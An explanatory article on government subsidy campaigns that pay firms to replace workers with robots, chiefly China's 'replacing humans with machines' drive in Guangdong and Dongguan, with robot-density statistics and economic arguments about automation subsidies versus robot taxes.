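# State subsidy campaigns to replace labor with machines, and their political effects

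## What machine-substitution campaigns are and why governments start them

A machine-substitution campaign is a government drive that pays firms to replace labor with machines and sets targets for doing so. The best-known example is China's *jiqi huanren*, "replacing humans with machines". From about 2012, Guangdong, the manufacturing province next to Hong Kong, and then other industrial provinces promoted it with public money for factories that automated. The city of Dongguan began paying firms under that name in 2014. A year later, a maker of mobile phone modules there opened a "workerless factory" with robots along its conveyor belts. The opening made headlines in China's major newspapers, and the new line made the firm eligible for the city's subsidy, according to Huang's *Replacing Humans with Machines*. Japan and South Korea have also run robot incentives for decades.

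Machine-substitution campaigns differ from other state support for industry in what the money buys. General industrial policy promotes a sector, such as electric cars or solar panels, because the state wants more of what that sector makes. A machine-substitution subsidy can go to a furniture plant as readily as to a phone maker, provided the plant changes how it produces. Research funding pays for the invention of a machine, regardless of who will use it. Ordinary tax relief for investment lowers the cost of a forklift, an oven or a robot alike, and the tax office does not track how many workers the purchase replaced. Dongguan did track job reductions under its program. By the end of 2015, 1,262 enterprises had applied, with a total investment of more than 10 billion yuan and a reduction of 71,000 jobs, according to a *People's Daily* report that Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2019) translate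 in *The Rise of Robots in China*.

Some measures are borderline cases. Japan has let firms write off robots faster than their normal life would justify, which is a tax break but favors a single class of machine. China's 2015 national plan, Made in China 2025, is general industrial policy but also sets targets for the number of robots in factories.

Campaigns center on demand-side subsidies, public money for firms that buy or use robots rather than firms that make them. Ma (2024), in *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?*, puts the usual rate in Chinese cities at 5 to 30 percent of the cost of buying or leasing the equipment. Chinese governments also subsidized robot makers. Cheng and colleagues report that subsidies accounted for 40 percent of the net profits of the country's four listed robotics firms in 2016. Support for makers affects a factory's choice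 between workers and machines only if it leads to better or cheaper robots, whereas a demand-side subsidy affects that choice directly.

The effect of that choice on employment depends on two effects distinguished by economists who model automation task by task, above all Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labor when a machine takes over a task. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labor when cheaper production lets a firm or an economy grow. Shen Kaikai, who owns a factory with about 250 workers in Zhejiang province, described both in an interview for ChinaFile's *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China's Push for Automation*. When a job that took ten people comes to need only five, Shen gives the other five different work and might use them to open a new production line. The five lost posts are the displacement effect,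 and the jobs on the new line, if there are orders to fill it, are the productivity effect. Shen added that this worked because the factory automated slowly and on a small scale, and because it rarely had enough workers anyway.

### Counting the robots

Most statistics on automation count industrial robots, and most of those come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body. IFR's *Industrial Robots* follows the International Organization for Standardization's definition, which covers machines that handle objects or tools under automatic control, move along at least three programmable axes, and can be reprogrammed for different jobs. They may be fixed in place or mobile. A welding arm that can be reprogrammed to paint counts as a robot, but a conveyor belt or a machine that can only seal boxes does not, even if it replaces many workers. The Chinese campaigns also subsidized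 other kinds of automation. To find the municipal subsidies, Ma had to search for "automation" and "smart devices" as well as "robot", so robot counts capture only part of what the campaigns paid for.

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing workers. It lets researchers compare countries of different sizes, but a new estimate of the workforce can change it as much as installing many new robots.

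| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robot density, 2024 | Robot density, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 | 193 |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% | 446 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| World | more than 600,000 | +11% | 132 | 152 |

The installation figures come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). The 2025 density figures for Korea and the world come from IFR's *Press Releases* (2026), and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) relays those for Japan and China. The 2024 column is from IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*.

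China now installs almost ten times as many robots a year as Japan and accounts for 59 percent of the world's installations. In 2012, as the Guangdong campaign began, factories in China bought 23,000 robots, 14 percent of the world total. China still has far fewer robots per worker than Japan or Korea, and ranked nineteenth in the world on that measure in 2025. The fall in Korea's robot density is more likely to come from a change in how the IFR counts robots or workers than from a sudden scrapping of machines, because Korean factories installed 30,000 robots that year, about as many as in any year since 2019.

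In China's case, the counting certainly changed. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked the country third in the world in robot density for 2023, level with Germany and Japan. A year later, after China's National Bureau of Statistics had updated its labor market data, the IFR ranked it twenty-second. Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, quotes a robotics specialist at the standards body ASTM International who welcomed the correction and warned that analysts would have to rethink how they see China as a robot power. Evertiq reports that Chinese density rose 147 percent between 2020 and 2025, to 193, which implies about 78 in 2020. The 2020 figure before the revision, which Ma uses, was 246.

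This matters for judging the campaign because robot density was one of its official targets. The industry ministry's 2013 guidance set a target of 100 robots per 10,000 workers. Made in China 2025, as Cheng and colleagues summarize it, aimed for 150 by 2020. According to Ma, the 2021 robotics plan raised the goal to 500 by 2025. On the revised count, China reached 193 in 2025, far short of 500. But 500 was roughly double the density that officials then believed they had, and on the revised count density has more than doubled since 2020. China therefore missed the target if it is read as a level, but met it if it is read as a rate of growth.

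### Factory labor in China

The production-line workers of Guangdong are mostly migrants from the countryside, whose household registration (*hukou*) limits their access to services in the city where they work. They change jobs often. One worker at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn told Huang's team in 2018 that nobody there felt at home, and that a dismissed worker could simply go elsewhere. Basic pay is low, and Huang found that in Dongguan overtime usually supplies about two-thirds of monthly income. Employers can therefore push workers out without severance pay by withholding overtime until they resign. The only legal union organization is the All-China Federation of Trade Unions (ACFTU), and any union inside a firm is a branch of it. The Trade Union Law entitles workers to form a branch once a firm has 25 employees, but private Chinese-owned firms may have none. Veteran workers at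 a Dongguan furniture company had no union when they stopped work over a new machine.

### Motives

Chinese officials have most readily cited labor shortages as their reason. From the early 2000s, employers on the coast faced what the press called a "migrant labor famine". Huang attributes it to the one-child policy, better schooling in an economy that still needed mostly unskilled workers, new jobs in the inland provinces that kept people closer to home, and the insecurity of migrant life. Data from Cheng and colleagues support the demographic part of this explanation. Growth in China's working-age population peaked at 17.7 million people in 2003 and then slowed, and from 2015 that population shrank. Robot sales began to climb at about the same time as the slowdown and accelerated as it deepened. This timing cannot show that one trend caused the other, but it fits what factory owners like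 Shen say about hiring.

Rising wages reflect the same labor shortage. Manufacturing wages in China rose 9.7 percent a year in real terms between 2005 and 2016, and by 2015 an hour of factory labor there cost an estimated $3.30, more than in Malaysia, Thailand or Vietnam. Ageing underlies both the shortage and the rising wages, and it is the motive most likely to last. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the IFR expects demographic change and the resulting labor shortages to keep driving demand for robots.

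Scarce workers and rising wages don't by themselves explain the subsidies, because they already give firms a good reason to buy machines. Ma points out that firms with poor access to credit pay too much for capital and so automate less than would be efficient, which could justify a subsidy. Governments have mostly argued instead that the country needs more advanced industry than the market would build on its own.

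One motive is "upgrading", or moving to higher-value production, which was Dongguan's declared purpose for its program. Made in China 2025 made upgrading a national strategy. The idea has a historical significance in China that it lacks elsewhere. A 2016 national plan attributes the country's humiliations since the Opium War to the industrial revolutions it missed, when China "fell into backwardness and took beatings". Cheng and colleagues searched ten years of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and found 346 reports on industrial robots. These reports referred to an industrial, technological or robot revolution 206 times and to unemployment or job replacement 85 times. Even the reports that mentioned unemployment or job replacement were generally positive. Government documents promoting robots seldom mention job loss.

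Besides upgrading industry, the campaigns aim to create a home market for domestic robot makers. In *Getting robots in ‘our own hands’*, Andreoni, Frattini and Prodi (2024) compare this aim to Xi Jinping's insistence that the Chinese people must hold their own rice bowl. They find that China had become the robotized factory of the world while still relying heavily on foreign robots. About seven in ten of the municipal policies that Ma identified also favored locally made machines. Chinese suppliers held 57 percent of the home market in 2024, according to the IFR, and 55 percent in 2025, according to Xinhua. Their recent gains may have paused, but foreign firms no longer dominate.

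Scholars infer that labor unrest is one motive for these campaigns, though officials rarely say so. Huang lists it, along with the shortage of migrant workers, among the worries that prompted cities to act in the mid-2010s. Because strikes also pushed up wages, it is hard to tell whether a city that subsidized robots after a wave of strikes was responding to the unrest or to the cost of labor.

A statistical study by Ma related cities' adoption of robot subsidies to their characteristics in the preceding years. Cities with more fiscal revenue and more large manufacturers were more likely to adopt a subsidy, while the average wage made no detectable difference. This does not rule out wages as a motive, because the method removes whatever affects a whole province in a given year, and with it most of the wage gap between the coast and the interior. The results suggest that, among cities under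 similar pressure, those with more money and more large firms were more likely to subsidize.

China's main motive has changed over time. The local campaigns began because labor was scarce and expensive, and officials gave them the goal of upgrading industry. Since 2015 upgrading has been the main motive, increasingly with Chinese-made robots, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 stresses technological self-reliance and the modernization of traditional industries.

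Japan's government seems to have been more interested in making robots than in saving labor. Andreoni and colleagues treat the country's robot leasing company, low-interest loans and fast write-offs as parts of an industrial policy that helped it become a world leader in robot technology. A leasing company helps robot makers because it is a steady customer and spares users the purchase price. Korea's main motive was industrial catch-up, above all in electronics, which had 54 percent of the country's robots in 2020, against a world average of 25 percent. Both judgments are based on the design of the measures and the pattern of robot use, which is weaker evidence than the Chinese plans, in which the government states its aims.

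## How a subsidy changes a firm's decision to automate

A factory owner who is considering a robot has to compare a one-time price with wages that fall due every month. The usual method is to work out the robot's user cost, which is what a machine costs its owner per year, and set it against the labor cost that the robot would save in a year. If the saving is larger, the firm automates. The method goes back to a 1967 paper on taxes and investment by the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson. In its simplest form, the user cost is:

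price × (1 − subsidy) × (interest + depreciation) + running cost

The price covers the machine and its installation. The subsidy is the fraction of the price the government pays, so a firm with a 15 percent subsidy pays 85 percent of it. Interest is the rate on the loan used to buy the robot or, if the firm uses its own money, the return that money could have earned elsewhere. Depreciation is the share of its value the machine loses each year through wear and age. Running cost covers electricity, maintenance and programming. A purchase subsidy does not reduce running cost, so it lowers the yearly cost of a robot by a smaller percentage than it lowers the price.

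### A worked example

Suppose a furniture maker is considering a robot that costs 400,000 yuan (all the figures in this example are invented). Interest at 8 percent and depreciation at 12 percent come to 80,000 yuan a year, and power and maintenance add 20,000, so the robot's user cost is 100,000 yuan a year. The robot would take over one job on each of two shifts, but somebody would have to spend two-fifths of a working week tending it, so the firm would save 1.6 posts. At 60,000 yuan a year per post, that saves 96,000 yuan, which is 4,000 less than the user cost, so the firm doesn't buy the robot.

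Now the city offers a 15 percent subsidy. The firm's share of the price falls to 340,000 yuan, 20 percent of that is 68,000, and with 20,000 in running costs the robot costs 88,000 yuan a year. The firm buys it and saves 8,000 yuan a year. A 5 percent subsidy would have brought the annual cost down to 96,000 yuan, the firm's break-even point, so the city paid about three times what it needed to.

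A competitor's layout lets the same robot save two full posts, worth 120,000 yuan, so the firm would have bought it at full price. If it collects the 60,000-yuan subsidy, the money is a pure transfer from the public to the firm's owners, and the number of robots and jobs is the same as without the program.

The city usually cannot tell these two firms apart. A robot pays for itself if it saves at least 1.47 posts with the subsidy, or 1.67 without it, so the subsidy changes the decision only for firms between those two numbers. The share of subsidized investment that would not have happened without the subsidy is called additionality, and it depends on how many applicants fall in that range. If three applicants in ten do, the city pays 600,000 yuan for three extra robots, or 200,000 yuan each, which is half the price of a robot. In a study of 244 municipal subsidies, Ma tries to measure what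 Chinese cities got for their money. Official counts of jobs replaced by machines also fail to separate out firms that would have automated anyway, and Dongguan's figure of 71,000 probably includes cuts at such firms.

A subsidy's effect also depends on its terms. Cheng, Drozd and colleagues (2021), in *The Future of Labor*, quote the rules of Foshan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong, which paid 12 percent of the value of locally made machines, up to 3 million yuan per firm per year. At that rate the furniture maker's robot costs 90,400 yuan a year, and the firm buys it. But a firm reaches the cap once it has bought 25 million yuan's worth of machines. After that, another robot costs the full 100,000 yuan a year, so the subsidy no longer affects whether the firm buys it. The cap protects the city's budget, but it makes the subsidy close to a lump sum for the biggest buyers.

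Robots have tended to get cheaper, but the simple formula assumes their price stays constant. Adjusted for quality, it fell by a factor of five between 1990 and 2004. The fuller formula that Cheng, Drozd and colleagues use counts an expected fall in price as a cost of owning the machine now. If the furniture maker expects robots to be 4 percent cheaper next year, its user cost this year rises from 100,000 to about 114,000 yuan, which gives it good reason to wait.

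A subsidy that firms expect to end leads some of them to buy earlier than they had planned. For a firm that was going to buy a robot next year at full price, a 15 percent discount available only this year cuts the cost of having the robot a year early to about 35,000 yuan, including running costs. If the firm buys this year, the statistics don't distinguish its purchase from one that would never have happened without the subsidy. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) note in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that House and Shapiro found an unusually large response to a temporary American tax break for investment and attributed it to the break being temporary.

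### How firms respond to wages and machine prices

In the example, the furniture maker would have bought without any subsidy if the cost of a post had risen from 60,000 to 62,500 yuan. If firms decide this way, robot purchases should rise where wages rise. This is hard to check because wages are high where firms are productive, and productive firms also buy robots for other reasons.

Fan, Hu and Tang (2021), in *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China*, compared neighboring cities on opposite sides of a provincial border, which have similar economies but may have different minimum wages. They measured robot adoption using customs records of firms' robot imports. Between 2008 and 2012, a 10 percent higher minimum wage raised the probability that a firm adopted robots by 0.11 percentage points. That is large relative to the average probability of 0.19 percent, but amounts to about one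 extra firm in nine hundred. Between 2004 and 2007 the effect was negligible.

The break-even rule is one possible explanation for the difference between the two periods. If a post cost 30,000 yuan, the furniture maker's robot would save 48,000 yuan a year, and a 10 percent raise would increase that to 52,800, still far below the robot's cost. At 60,000 yuan a post, the same percentage raise increases the saving to 105,600 yuan, enough to make the robot worth buying. Wages have little effect on automation until they bring a firm near the break-even point. Other things also changed between the periods, including the robots, so this explanation is only plausible.

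Freeman and co-authors (2020) also used customs data, for 2001 to 2012, and also found that minimum wages raised robot adoption. Fan and colleagues found the strongest effect in industries that rely on skilled labor and among productive, private and coastal firms, while Freeman's team found it in labor-intensive industries with routine work and among large firms. In *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same border comparison to American manufacturing plants between 1992 and 2021. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised adoption at these plants by about 8 percent relative to the mean. The proportional effect in China was several times larger, though the base adoption rate there was about two firms in a thousand.

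Freeman's team also estimated that one robot in China replaced about 15 workers on average, almost ten times as many as in the invented example. Even at 30,000 yuan a worker, that would save 450,000 yuan a year, and no firm would need a subsidy to buy one. Either the early importers had far more to gain than a typical firm, or a robot usually came with other machinery that replaced some of the workers. In either case, an average over early buyers is a poor guide to the robots that a subsidy adds, because firms found those barely worth having.

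Firms may also automate because they are not sure they can find workers at any wage. In *COVID-19, Migrants, and Automation in China*, Jiang and Li studied the years 2020 to 2022, when lockdowns and health codes kept rural migrants from reaching factories and the supply of migrant labor fell by nearly 60 percent at its worst. Counties that had depended more on migrants afterwards filed more robot patents, with no change in patents overall. The increase came mostly in places where local workers were already scarce. Patents measure invention, not purchases, but the same reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to buy a robot. If unfilled jobs create a one-in-ten chance each year of losing a contract worth 50,000 yuan in profit, the furniture maker should add 5,000 yuan a year to the robot's expected savings, which is enough to make it buy without a subsidy.

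Evidence on how firms respond to the price of machines is harder to find, because most firms face the same world price for a robot. Cheng, Drozd and colleagues measured this response using the subsidies under Made in China 2025. Their data came from a survey of 1,618 manufacturing firms in five provinces, with accounts for 2015 to 2017. The survey recorded what each firm spent on industrial robots, computer-controlled machine tools and other equipment, and what subsidy it received for each.

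The researchers wanted to know how automation affects the labor share, the part of a firm's value added that goes to its workers. Comparing firms that automate with firms that don't would be misleading. A firm with booming orders may raise its prices, which lowers its labor share, and also buy robots to keep up, so the robots would appear to have lowered the share when they had not. They therefore used subsidies as an instrument, an outside influence on robot buying that is unrelated to a firm's own business conditions. Subsidies varied because local governments set their own rates and favored different industries. After removing whatever was common to a city or an industry, the researchers measured how much a higher subsidy raised automation investment per production worker, and how much that investment changed the labor share.

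Those two responses give a preferred estimate of 3.8 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and automation capital, with a range of 3 to 4.5 across specifications. An elasticity of 3.8 means that a firm increases its automation capital per production worker by 3.8 percent when that capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the work it replaces.

A subsidy's effect on the labor share depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above or below 1. At exactly 1, a firm responds to machines that are 1 percent cheaper by using 1 percent more of them per worker, so its spending on machines relative to wages stays the same and the labor share does not change. Above 1, the firm adds machines faster than their price falls, so machines take a growing share of its income. At 3.8, and with wages unchanged, the average subsidy of 12 percent among subsidized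 firms raises automation capital per production worker by about 63 percent. Spending on automation relative to production wages rises by about 43 percent, even after the discount. The most cautious estimates imply that each percentage point of subsidy lowers an automating firm's labor share by about 0.26 points. A 12 percent subsidy would therefore lower the labor share, which averaged just under 50 percent, by about 3 points.

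A firm's labor share can fall without job losses or lower wages if its income grows enough. In a simplified version of the model that Cheng, Drozd and colleagues fitted to their sample, automating firms almost doubled their automation capital and raised their value added by 25 percent, while their employment rose by about 1 percent. Their labor share fell by 4 percentage points. Because these firms produced only 23.5 percent of the sample's value added, the labor share of the whole sample fell by about 1 point. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that the labor share in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries is so high that more automation would raise wages even as it reduced the labor share.

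The estimate rests on few firms. Only 171 of the 1,618 invested in automation during those years, 37 of them received subsidies for it, and 143 entered the main regressions. When the researchers used each firm's own subsidy rate, the link between subsidy and investment was too weak to be reliable. The link was much stronger when they used the average rate for the firm's city and industry, which is probably closer to what the firm expected to receive, and the elasticity hardly changed. The estimate also depends on what the labor share would have been without automation, which nobody can observe. Assuming a share of 60 percent gives an elasticity of 3.8, and assuming 66 percent gives about 3. It is safer to conclude that the elasticity is well above 1 than to rely on any particular value.

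Subsidized firms were also larger, averaging 791 employees against 307 in the whole sample, so cities may have chosen firms that were already successful. Controlling for size and party connections did not overturn the result. A more basic limit is that the regressions cover only firms that were already buying automation equipment. They show how much more such a firm buys when the price falls, but not how a subsidy affects a firm like the furniture maker, which is deciding whether to buy its first robot.

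### The case for subsidies

So far the example has counted only the firm's own costs and savings. Whether the subsidy is good for the economy depends on whether these match the costs and savings to everybody.

Suppose the firm pays 8 percent interest only because banks are wary of small private manufacturers, while the country's savings would otherwise earn 5 percent. The robot then costs the economy 17 percent of 400,000 yuan plus 20,000 yuan in running costs, or 88,000 yuan a year. It saves labor worth 96,000 yuan, so the economy loses 8,000 yuan a year if the firm doesn't buy it. The 15 percent subsidy lowers the firm's cost to the same 88,000 yuan, which makes the robot worth buying. Ma makes this argument for subsidizing firms with poor access to credit.

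But it justifies only some subsidies. A large company that already borrows at 5 percent has no such problem, and subsidizing it would push its cost below the true cost. A discount is also an indirect way to help a firm that cannot raise the remaining 340,000 yuan. A loan guarantee or a leasing company like Japan's would address the financing problem directly.

A second reason to subsidize automation is that firms learn from one another. The first firm in a district to put a robot on a furniture line finds out which joints it can sand, how long it takes to reprogram, and whom to call when it stops. Competitors can learn the same things by watching the firm or hiring its engineers. Because the first firm pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, too few firms go first. The furniture maker's robot falls 4,000 yuan a year short, but buying it would be worthwhile for the economy if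 the lessons were worth more than that to other firms. Foshan's program appears to have been designed to spread such lessons, since each year it gave ten firms 8 million yuan apiece to serve as automation demonstrations. But candidates needed annual sales of at least 50 million yuan and at least 30 million yuan of investment in automation, which excluded most of the small firms with the worst access to credit.

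Robot purchases can also benefit domestic robot makers and later buyers, because a larger home market lets the makers spread their development costs and improve their machines. This argument for a subsidy is weaker when firms buy imported robots, which helps explain why Foshan paid 12 percent for machines made in the city and 8 percent for others. It also applies only while the makers are still learning.

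Some American evidence suggests that cheaper equipment can raise employment. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, studied a tax break that lets firms write off new equipment faster. Counties whose industries stood to benefit a lot from it had 3.3 percent more investment and 2 percent more employment than counties that stood to benefit little, with no change in wages. But the tax break covered all kinds of equipment, including trucks and tools that make workers more useful. A campaign that pays for machines because they replace workers would probably do less for employment.

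### The case that automation is already excessive

Now suppose that the furniture maker's workers could earn only 45,000 yuan elsewhere if they lost their jobs. The firm still saves 60,000 yuan a post, or 96,000 yuan a year for the 1.6 posts the robot replaces. The economy saves only what the workers can produce in their next jobs, which is 1.6 × 45,000, or 72,000 yuan. The other 24,000 yuan moves from the workers to the firm. Even at the 5 percent interest rate, the robot costs 88,000 yuan a year, so the economy loses 16,000 yuan a year. Unlike in the credit example, the subsidy here leads the firm to buy a robot that makes the economy worse off.

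Some workers earn more than their next-best job would pay, either because they bargained for it or because their employer pays extra to keep turnover low and effort high. Firms are most tempted to automate these jobs. According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, a study co-written by Acemoglu found that American firms since 1980 have often automated to get rid of workers with above-market pay. By the study's estimate, this offset 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains that automation could have brought.

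Taxes can create the same gap between what a firm saves and what the economy saves. If 18,000 of the 60,000 yuan that a job costs is tax, the firm counts that tax as a saving when it cuts the job, but the government loses the revenue. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the United States taxes labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. Its effective tax rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

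Their model treats production as a range of tasks, ordered by how good people are at them compared with machines. Firms automate up to the point where a machine and a worker cost the same. Automating one more task there saves the firm almost nothing, but it displaces workers just as it would if machines did the task far better. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. If taxes and wage bargaining already hold employment below its best level, returning these tasks to workers costs little and restores valuable jobs. A purchase subsidy instead leads firms to automate more of these tasks, because it changes the decision only where a firm was close to indifferent.

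Acemoglu and colleagues find that, if other taxes stay as they are, the best remedy is a 10.15 percent tax on automation. Firms would then automate a task only if that cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent. By their calculation, the tax would raise employment by 1.14 percent and the labor share by 1.93 percentage points. The furniture maker's competitor would still buy its robot, which cuts the cost of the work from 120,000 to 100,000 yuan. The furniture maker would not buy one even with its credit problem solved, because its cost would fall by only 8 percent, from 96,000 to 88,000 yuan.

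In their model, firms would automate the right amount without further intervention if the government taxed capital at about 27 percent and labor at about 18 percent. They would pair a 12.9 percent automation tax with a lower general tax on capital, because better machines for tasks that are already automated raise the demand for people to do the remaining ones. On this view, a subsidy is good for workers when it replaces an old robot with a better one, but bad for them when it replaces a manual line with a robot that is barely profitable.

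The case depends heavily on how much more capital savers supply when the return rises. Zwick (2020), in *Discussion of "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*, pointed out that Acemoglu and colleagues set this elasticity at 0.67, while House and Shapiro's estimate is between 6 and 14. In the formula for the best tax on capital, the tax divided by one minus the tax is inversely proportional to the elasticity. If 6 replaces 0.67 and nothing else changes, the best rate drops from about 27 percent to about 4, which is less than the United States charged in the 2010s. Zwick also objected that the model assumes capital markets have no frictions, which excludes the main reason to subsidize a firm like the furniture maker.

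*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) considers credit constraints on workers rather than firms. A displaced worker's income drops, then partly recovers as the worker finds or trains for another occupation. Most displaced workers can't borrow against that later income to avoid cutting back sharply, so money in the early years is worth far more to them than the market interest rate implies. Firms use the market rate to weigh present costs against future profits and ignore when their workers lose income, so they automate too fast. The paper's best policy lengthens the half-life of the transition, the time it takes to get halfway, from 16 years to 22.

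The tax brings society as a whole a modest gain, equivalent to 0.20 percent more consumption. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations 0.08 percent. Paying displaced workers directly could help them as much, but it would cost about $20,000 for the average worker, far more than the United States budgets for its existing program for workers who lose jobs to trade. Ma's argument for subsidies assumes that factories cannot borrow, while this argument for a tax assumes that workers cannot, so a government choosing between them has to judge which group has more trouble getting credit.

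The remaining arguments for a robot tax are about inequality. They have to overcome a theorem of Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, under which a government should not tax goods that firms use to make other goods, including robots. It should let firms produce as efficiently as they can and redistribute afterwards. The theorem assumes that the government can tax each kind of labor at its own rate. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, point out that real governments can see people's incomes but not what kind of workers they are. If the government is generous to people with routine workers' incomes, skilled workers can qualify by working fewer hours. A robot tax helps because it raises routine wages relative to skilled ones, which gives skilled workers less reason to cut their hours to collect the transfer.

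In their model, the robot tax is useful only while older routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working. Young people can choose a different occupation, and protecting routine wages would discourage them from doing so. The tax therefore falls to zero as the older workers retire. Governments would find it hard to keep to that schedule, since in every later decade there would again be routine workers who had already chosen their occupation and would benefit from a new tax.

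Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about how factories work. They mainly need to know how robots change wages at each level of the income distribution, which they take from existing estimates for the United States. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, quotes Werning as saying that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax may fall as robots spread, even while inequality grows, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages.

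| | Reason for the tax | Best tax on robots | Later on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Taxes and wage bargaining hold employment too low | 10.15% | Unnecessary if taxes on capital and labor reach their best levels |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | About 5%, rising to 7% over a decade | Roughly zero by year 25 |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Income tax cannot single out routine workers | 5.1% in the decade from 2018 | 2.2%, then 0.6%, then zero |
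| Costinot and Werning | Income tax cannot single out the workers who lose | 1% to 3.7% | May fall as robots spread |

All four calculations use American data and leave out firms' credit problems and what factories learn from one another, so they don't show the right policy for Guangdong. They are still useful for comparison, because the usual Chinese subsidy, at 5 to 30 percent of the price, has the opposite sign and is mostly larger. A 5 percent tax would raise the furniture maker's cost to 104,000 yuan a year, while a 15 percent subsidy lowers it to 88,000. To justify that difference, a city would need evidence that its firms are short of credit or that neighboring firms learn from them. It would also need to know what happens to the workers the machines replace. At the 5 percent interest rate, and with no spillovers, the furniture maker's robot is worth having if those workers can find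 jobs that pay at least 55,000 yuan a year.

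## How China's local governments ran the campaign

The central government set national goals for automation and left cities to write the rules and pay most of the subsidies. Ma counted two cities with a subsidy for robot buyers in 2014 and 93 in 2023, about a third of the country's cities. The average subsidy rate was 17.5 percent, and about 85 percent of the policies set no condition on a firm's size or qualifications.

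### From slogan to national plan

Zhejiang was among the first provinces to adopt the slogan "replacing humans with machines," at the end of 2012. It was one of four replacements in the province's economic program, along with swapping low-value factories for better ones, building upward to save land, and moving sales from wholesale markets to the internet.

The industry ministry's 2013 guidance on robots then gave cities a national document to cite. Dongguan's government cited it in August 2014 in its *Opinions on Accelerating the Industrial Robot and Intelligent Equipment Industry* (2014). When the State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015) appeared nine months later, some cities were already paying firms to automate. The national strategy presented the coming decade as the first of three in which China would become a leading manufacturing power, and it gave local officials new terms for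 programs they had already begun.

Guangdong set out its most detailed targets in its Economic and Information Commission's *Special Action Plan for the Robot Industry (2015–2017)*, dated December 2015. The commission wanted 1,950 larger manufacturers to try out robots by the end of 2017: more than 500 in 2015, 650 in 2016 and 750 in 2017. Together they were to install 50,000 new robots, half of them Chinese-made. Factories that adopted robots were to cut their labor costs by 30 percent and raise output per worker by 10 percent.

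The last two targets are hard to reconcile. If a factory makes the same amount with 30 percent fewer workers, output per worker rises by 43 percent. A rise of only 10 percent would mean that output fell by almost a quarter, or that much of the saving in labor costs came from lower pay. The commission may have meant labor costs on the automated lines alone.

Guangdong's robot density target was also less ambitious than it looked. The commission aimed for 50 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers by 2017, which it said would put the province among the country's leaders. By the IFR's count at the time, China as a whole already had 49 in 2015 and reached 97 in 2017. Guangdong also counted the driverless carts that carry parts around a factory as industrial robots, which made the target easier to reach.

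### The 943 billion yuan

Xinhua (2015) reported on March 27 that Guangdong would invest 943 billion yuan ($152 billion) to replace workers with robots within three years, under a plan that covered 1,950 companies. Other journalists described the investment as state spending, including He in *US$154 billion rise of the robots planned for Pearl River Delta manufacturing* and Shine in *Factories turn to robots amid labor woes*.

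The sum is far too large for that. It comes to 484 million yuan for each of the 1,950 companies and almost 19 million yuan for each of the 50,000 robots. Ma puts the average price of a robot at $40,000, or about 250,000 yuan, so the sum is about 75 times what the robots would have cost. Installation and programming add to the price, but not enough to explain that difference.

Xinhua's figure almost certainly describes what companies were expected to spend on "technical renovation", the Chinese planning term for investment that upgrades existing factories. This included robots, but also larger production lines, new software, cleaner boilers and more efficient motors. In October 2014 Guangdong's provincial government office (2014) set a goal of more than 900 billion yuan of such investment in 2015–17, with yearly targets of 250 billion, 300 billion and 360 billion. The two figures cover the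 same province and period and are nearly equal, but Xinhua did not break its number down, so the match remains an inference. The province continued to set such targets. The commission's *Three-Year Action Plan for Technical Renovation (2018–2020)* (2018) called for 2 trillion yuan of investment by more than 25,000 firms.

Under the 2014 document, the province itself would contribute 7.5 billion yuan over three years, or 0.8 percent of 943 billion. Part of that would be equity stakes and interest subsidies for large projects, so the province could hope to recover some of it.

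It also offered firms a reward tied to tax. For three years after a firm finished a renovation, the province would return 60 percent of its share of any increase in the firm's tax payments, cities 50 percent of theirs, and counties 40 percent. If a renovated plant brought each of the three levels an extra 100,000 yuan a year, the firm would get back 150,000 yuan, half of what the three governments gained. This reward favors firms that expand. A firm that only replaces workers with machines pays little extra tax, because value-added tax does not depend on how the firm divides its income between wages and profit.

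The province spent far less on these rewards than the headline figure of 943 billion yuan. For 2020, Guangdong's Department of Industry and Information Technology budgeted about 800 million yuan for them, mainly for projects that firms had finished in 2017. Even if tax rewards and city subsidies had brought public money to three times the province's 7.5 billion yuan, it would have made up less than 3 percent of the 943 billion.

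### Dongguan's program

Dongguan had more than 80,000 manufacturers, many of them assembling goods for foreign brands. Sharif and Huang report in *Upgrading the Workshop of the World* that the city's economy shrank in early 2009, after the financial crisis, for the first time in thirty years of industrialization. Its larger industrial firms produced 80,000 yuan per worker in 2013, while Guangdong's 2015 target for all industrial firms in the province was 195,000.

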